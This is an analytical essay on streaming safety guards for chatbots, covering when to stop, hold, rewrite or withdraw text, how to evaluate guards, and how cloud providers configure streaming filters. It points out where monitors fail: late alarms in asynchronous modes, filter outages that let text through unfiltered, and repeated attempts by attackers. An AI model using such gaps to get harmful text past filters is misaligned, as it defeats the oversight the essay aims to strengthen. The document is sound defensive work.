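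Many guards, including StreamGuard, use language models of the same general kind as GPT-2. They can still lower their score after a warning, because they calculate a new score after each word from all the text so far. But they compute their representation of the dangerous advice before the warning appears. It is unknown whether this makes them slow to respond to retractions, because the garden-path sentences became clear within three or four words and none of these experiments tested harmful text.

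### Same opening, opposite endings

A better test would use pairs of texts with the same prompt and opening, one ending safe and the other harmful. After the first four sentences about the wasps, the safe text could describe the uncle's burns and advise calling pest control, while the harmful one could say, "He hasn't seen a wasp since, so give it a try."

When a harmful and a harmless text start with the same words, a guard must give both the same score until they diverge, so it can label at most one of them correctly. A guard that reads only the shared prompt therefore can't exceed 50% accuracy on such pairs. To do better, a guard must use the words after the split, and researchers can count how many it needs.

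Researchers can't tell from the pairs alone whether the score before the split was a good forecast, because the pairs make safe and harmful endings equally common, which may not be true in practice. For each opening, they would need to sample perhaps 100 continuations from the chatbot and have people label them. This would estimate the true share of harmful endings to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error). No guard can make a better forecast than that true share by reading the opening more carefully. The same chatbot should also write both endings in a pair, so that differences in style don't reveal which one is harmful.

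Tests should group the pairs by construction, such as late negation, quotation or change of frame. An average over all pairs could hide a guard's failure on retractions if it handles quotations well. Some texts should also contain harm that the ending can't undo, such as a private address followed by a request not to visit, to check that the guard doesn't lower its score just because the ending sounds responsible.

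Several people should judge each text at every cut-off, before seeing what comes next, and say separately whether it is already unsafe and how likely it is to end unsafe. Tran and colleagues doubt that such labels can be reliable for conversations, because the judgments are highly subjective. Recording the share of people who give each answer would at least preserve the disagreement. The standard error of a share near 50% is about 16 percentage points with ten people and about 10 points with 25 people.

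The human judgments need not take very long. Kim and colleagues' volunteers took about 13 minutes to judge ten conversations comment by comment. At that pace, ten people could each judge all 800 texts (40 pairs for each of ten constructions) in about 17 hours, for a total of about 173 hours. In practice, more people would have to share the work so that nobody saw both texts in a pair. Writing the pairs and labelling the sampled continuations would take additional time.

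A similar problem has caused a dispute about classifying time series, such as heart traces, before they are complete. *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021) defends the practice against critics who argue that the same beginning often leads to different continuations. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) also warns about accidental lookalikes. For example, a search for the technical term "shapelets" finds pages about a puzzle piece whose "shape lets" it interlock. A test of guards likewise needs harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, as well as pairs of texts that share an opening but continue differently.

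No public data set appears to meet all these requirements. The table shows how close the nearest ones come.

| Data | Same opening, opposite endings? | Sorted by construction? | Human judgments before the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's timing test | No, all 813 responses are harmful | No | People marked the first unsafe sentence |
| FineHarm | No | No | No, a language model labelled the sentences |
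| Mishra and colleagues' pairs | Same prompts with opposite outcomes, but different openings | No | No, people judged finished responses |
| HateCheck | Similar short texts with opposite labels, but no systematic pairs with the same opening | Yes | No, people judged finished texts |
| Reddit conversations judged by Kim and colleagues' volunteers | No | No | Yes, two people per conversation |
| Kavumba and colleagues' rollouts | Yes, for some openings | No | No, Qwen3Guard judged the finished texts |

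About 490 of the prompts in Mishra and colleagues' collection drew both safe and harmful answers from the seven chatbots. Testing a guard on these answers would control for the prompt, since the guard couldn't succeed by judging the prompt alone. But most of the answers probably diverge within a few words, when one chatbot refuses and another complies.

Rollouts come closest to the proposed pairs, because each prefix already has 16 endings. Researchers could select prefixes with both safe and harmful endings, have people relabel them, and sort them by construction. But the existing rollouts cover only unsafe prompts, where many of the endings may again differ in whether the chatbot refuses or complies. Researchers would still need another source for examples of harmless questions that receive dangerous answers, or of dangerous advice that the chatbot later retracts.

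## What should a system do with an uncertain forecast?

Each time the guard scores a prefix, a streaming system has five options, and a forecast of 0.4 isn't enough on its own to choose among them.

| Choice | What the user notices | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release the text | Nothing | Harmful text may get through |
| Hold it back while the chatbot keeps writing | A pause | Slower answers |
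| Ask a stronger classifier | A pause, if the system holds the text meanwhile | More computation |
| Stop the answer | The answer breaks off | The rest may have been harmless or even useful |
| Withdraw text already shown | Text disappears from the screen | The user may have read or copied it |

### When stopping costs less than continuing

Take the choice between stopping and continuing. Let $V$ be the forecast, $C_H$ the cost of the further harm that the text will do if it ends up harmful, and $C_F$ the cost of a false stop. Continuing has an expected cost of $V \times C_H$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-V) \times C_F$. The system should therefore stop when

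$$V\,C_H > (1-V)\,C_F, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad V > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_H}$$

The threshold for stopping a text is 0.5 if the harm is as bad as a false stop, and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad. This rule assumes calibrated forecasts, so a guard with inflated scores will stop too many texts even if the company has weighed harm against false stops sensibly.

Suppose a user asks where a private person lives, and the chatbot's answer begins "Her home address is". The forecast probability that the answer will reveal the address is only 0.3, because the chatbot may well continue "not something I can share". If the company considers revealing the address 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless answer, the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15 from continuing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from stopping. The system should stop here, and at any forecast above about 2%. Once the address is on the screen, the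 forecast is 1, but the user has already seen it, so stopping can prevent only further disclosures, such as a phone number.

The grout-cleaning tip is harmful only in some contexts, and the right decision here depends on whether the user has seen it. The forecast was 0.8 after "scrub it in". The penalties below are invented.

| | Tip still hidden | Tip already on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of further harm | 10 | 1 |
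| Cost of a false stop | 1 | 10 |
| Threshold | 9% | 91% |
| Decision at a forecast of 80% | Stop | Continue |

If the system stops while the tip is still hidden from the user, it keeps dangerous advice from them, and a false stop only deprives them of a useful answer about grout. Stopping once the tip is visible prevents little further harm, and in one text out of five it cuts off the correction, which could include the warning about chlorine gas.

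While the tip is still hidden, the system can also wait. Stopping at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Waiting until the text retracts the tip or ends avoids that loss, so it is better if the delay is less than a fifth as bad as a false stop. Waiting for just one more sentence wouldn't help. The forecast would then be 40% or 90%, and the system would stop either way because both are far above the 9% threshold.

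### How many stops are mistakes?

Suppose a chatbot writes one million responses, of which 0.1% (1,000) are harmful. The guard has a recall of 95%. The table compares two false positive rates. A safe response counts as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point.

| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful responses missed | 50 | 50 |
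| Safe responses stopped | 49,950 | about 500 |
| Share of stops that are false | 98% | 34% |
| False stops for each harmful response stopped | 53 | 0.5 |

Someone who asks 20 harmless questions a day would run into a false stop about once a day at the higher rate, and about once every 100 days at the lower one.

The higher rate makes sense if one harmful response is worse than 53 false stops, which is plausible for nerve agent instructions but not for a rude joke. But a company that thinks it has set its threshold at 50% should be alarmed, because by the limit on alarms derived earlier, a calibrated guard with that threshold would stop at most 2,000 of the million responses, not 50,900.

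A company can reach the lower rate by raising the same guard's threshold, but this usually lowers recall too. If recall fell to 70%, the guard would miss 300 harmful responses instead of 50 and make about 49,450 fewer false stops. That is one more missed harmful response for every 198 false stops avoided. Whether that is a good trade again depends on the kind of harm.

### What a sentence of delay costs

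Holding text back causes less delay than one might expect. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay from SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence guard, by replaying finished responses as if a chatbot were writing them. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds.

If the chatbot pauses for every check, the guard adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Most of that delay disappears if the chatbot keeps writing into a hidden buffer during each check. At 160 tokens a second or slower, a ten-token chunk takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the guard finishes each check before the next chunk is ready. Only the final check then adds delay, which is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls slightly further behind each time and the total delay is 102.5 milliseconds.

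These figures measure how much later the answer finishes. The user also waits for the first ten-token chunk, which takes half a second at 20 tokens a second. Many real sentences are longer than ten tokens, and a guard on a busy server may be slower than in this simulation.

The choice of guard also affects how much processing time frequent checks take. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated running the full-text guard after every 32 tokens, which meant rereading the whole response each time. As responses got longer, the full-text guard's processing time rose much more steeply than that of the streaming version, which doesn't reprocess earlier tokens.

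SentGuard's delay catches a negation, a condition or a speaker's name at the end of a sentence, but not a retraction in the next one. Holding back one more sentence would catch "Never do this" after the advice about wet hands. It wouldn't catch the warning about chlorine gas, which comes two sentences after the tip, or the uncle's burns, which come three sentences after the advice to pour petrol into the wasps' nest.

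Buffering more sentences mainly delays the start of the answer. If sentences are ten tokens long and the model generates 20 tokens a second, buffering two more sentences makes the user wait one more second for the first words, and then the text appears at its normal speed. An operator could instead buffer extra sentences only when the guard's forecast is uncertain. SentGuard's "uncertain" label allows this, since the operator can use it either to keep monitoring or to step in.

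### Rewriting instead of stopping

While the text is hidden, the system can also delete the suspicious part and have the chatbot try again. The Qwen team tested this with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries, prompting the chatbot to reconsider when the streaming guard raised an alarm.

| | Safe answers without the guard | Safe answers with rewriting | Average extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers directly | 47.5% | 85.7% | 70 tokens |
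| Chatbot reasons first | 43.8% | 72.0% | 101 tokens |

A language model judge also rated the rewritten answers higher in quality. At 40 tokens a second, waiting for 70 tokens takes almost two seconds. Nearly all the test prompts were harmful, so most users of a real chatbot would wait far less.

A false alarm does less harm when the system rewrites the answer instead of cutting it off, because the user still gets an answer. Under the stopping rule, a company that rewrites can therefore set a lower threshold. But a 40-token buffer holds only a few sentences, and the system can't take back text it has already released.

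### Waiting for a second alarm

Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a response only after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe, which delays the flag by one token. If a guard misclassified one harmless token in 200, at random, it would make at least one mistake in about 87% of safe 400-token responses, but two in a row in only about 1%.

Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a phrase that causes a mistake at one token often causes another at the next. If the total number of mistakes stayed the same but half were immediately followed by another, the two figures would be about 63% and 39%. The rule filters out isolated errors but does little when the guard misclassifies a whole passage.

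Waiting for a second alarm causes more problems when the guard checks whole sentences. The system has to hold back the first suspicious sentence until the guard has checked the next one, or the user will see it before the second alarm. A guard that scores each sentence separately could also miss a private address, which may appear in only one sentence. A guard that rechecks all the text so far is less likely to miss it, because the address is still there at the next check.

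### Asking a stronger classifier

A company can tolerate many false alarms from a classifier that uses little compute if an alarm only triggers a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues tested their combination of a probe and a separate guard model on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system classifies real conversations without acting on the results.

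| | Share of traffic | Per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Probe asks for a closer look | about 5.5% | about 55,000 |
| Combined system refuses | 0.05% | about 500 |

About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on ended in a refusal. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report that its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers.

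The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so it isn't a false positive rate, but it does mean there were at most about 500 false stops per million exchanges, roughly as many as in the better column of the base-rate example. The traffic figures don't show how many harmful answers got through.

The probe needs a low threshold, because the stronger classifier can't catch a harmful answer that the probe missed. The stronger classifier gets the hardest cases, so its error rate will probably be higher on them than on ordinary text. It may also have to judge the text before the ending is written, which is why FreoStream predicts the continuation before blocking.

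A shadow deployment also lets developers compare an early alarm with the finished text, because the answer continues after the alarm. A company could get similar evidence from a live system by finishing a small random sample of stopped answers without showing users the rest.

### What deployed services do

The large providers document several of these choices. Microsoft's *Content streaming* covers Azure, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* covers Bedrock; both are cloud services through which companies rent language models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers the Claude models, and OpenAI describes extra checks for users it suspects of breaking its rules.

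| Service | When the text appears | If the check finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | After the filter has checked each chunk | The service blocks the chunk and returns an error |
| Microsoft, asynchronous | Immediately | The stream stops, up to about 1,000 characters late |
| AWS, default | After the guardrail has scanned each chunk | The guardrail applies the customer's policy before release |
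| AWS, asynchronous | Immediately | The guardrail blocks later chunks |
| Anthropic | As the model writes | The stream ends with a refusal notice |
| OpenAI, suspected users | After additional checks | No text appears |

Both cloud services hold text back unless the customer chooses otherwise. Microsoft limited its faster mode to approved customers in 2024 but had opened it to all customers by April 2026. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster mode for uses such as internal tools and creative writing. AWS warns that its guardrails can't mask sensitive information in the faster mode, which is a serious limitation because a system has to catch personal data before the user sees it.

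The chunks can be shorter than a sentence. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, agents on Bedrock apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default. In the grout-cleaning tip, the first check would come just after "vinegar", before the sentence ends. Customers can set a longer interval.

Sometimes a system has no filter result to act on. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message indicating this. The best available forecast is then the base rate. If that is 0.1%, the system should let the text through under the stopping rule unless the harm is more than 999 times as bad as a false stop. Letting unchecked text through is reasonable for an office assistant but harder to defend for a chatbot that can explain how to culture a pathogen.

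OpenAI warns in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that these checks can delay an answer or prevent it from appearing. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it says that an error about a suspicious cybersecurity request may arrive in the middle of a stream.

The documentation also shows how a false stop can affect users and developers. After a refusal, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Anthropic says it still charges users for the text written before an answer is cut off. False stops can also go unnoticed, since a refusal arrives as a successful response and a developer who monitors only errors won't see it.

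### Taking back text already shown

Microsoft tells developers who use the faster mode to remove text their application has already displayed if an alarm arrives late. It calls the brief appearance of such text "expected behavior". In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the lyrics as the model writes them, and flags about 990 characters as protected by copyright only after the application has received them all.

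Anthropic's approach also leads to withdrawals. A refusal can arrive after part of the answer has been sent, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard that part. If the application displays the answer as it arrives, the user will see that part disappear.

The benefit of withdrawing text depends on the reader. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or roughly 170 words, which a chatbot writing 40 tokens a second produces in about six seconds. Someone reading four words a second would read only about 25 of those words before the text disappeared, so withdrawal would spare a user most of an abusive passage they didn't ask for. But a user who wants instructions for a weapon can record the screen, and a program connected directly to the service has a copy of everything it received.

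Withdrawing the grout-cleaning tip without comment could backfire, because a user who had already read it would still have the idea but no warning. Replacing the tip with a notice that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas would be more useful.

### Stop early or wait?

Supporters of strict early stopping can argue that a false stop is easier to repair than a missed harmful answer. After a false stop, a user can rephrase the question or send it to a less capable model, as Anthropic suggests, but nobody can take back a working poison recipe once a user has read it. Attackers can also keep trying. If a guard misses 5% of harmful answers and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers could also exploit a guard that waits for retractions or one that excuses quotations.

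The strongest objection to strict stopping is that it mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. In the base-rate example, the guard stops 950 harmful answers and 49,950 harmless ones, some of which may have been safety warnings. Stricter checks on every answer are also a clumsy defence against repeated attempts, because the attempts themselves are evidence of misuse. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. That doesn't help if the first attempt succeeds or the attacker keeps opening new accounts.

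The argument for waiting is that forecasts improve on average as the text grows, and waiting does little harm while the text is hidden. If waiting half a second lets the guard read the condition that makes a sentence safe, there is no benefit to stopping sooner.

But a system can't know how long to wait. The retraction may come in the next sentence, three paragraphs later or never, and a system that holds all the text until the end is no longer streaming. The guard may also misjudge the kind of harm, for example by treating working instructions as part of a story. If the system releases those instructions while it waits for the context to become clear, it can't take them back.

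This objection is decisive for text already being sent to the user, but much weaker for text in a buffer. When the likely harm is lasting, as with weapon instructions or private addresses, a system should therefore stop before releasing the passage, even at a low predicted probability of harm. For insults, quotations, stories and household advice, it should hold a doubtful passage for a sentence or two, run a stronger classifier if the doubt remains, and then apply the stopping rule. If such a passage has already reached the screen, letting the answer continue or adding the missing warning is usually better than cutting it off.
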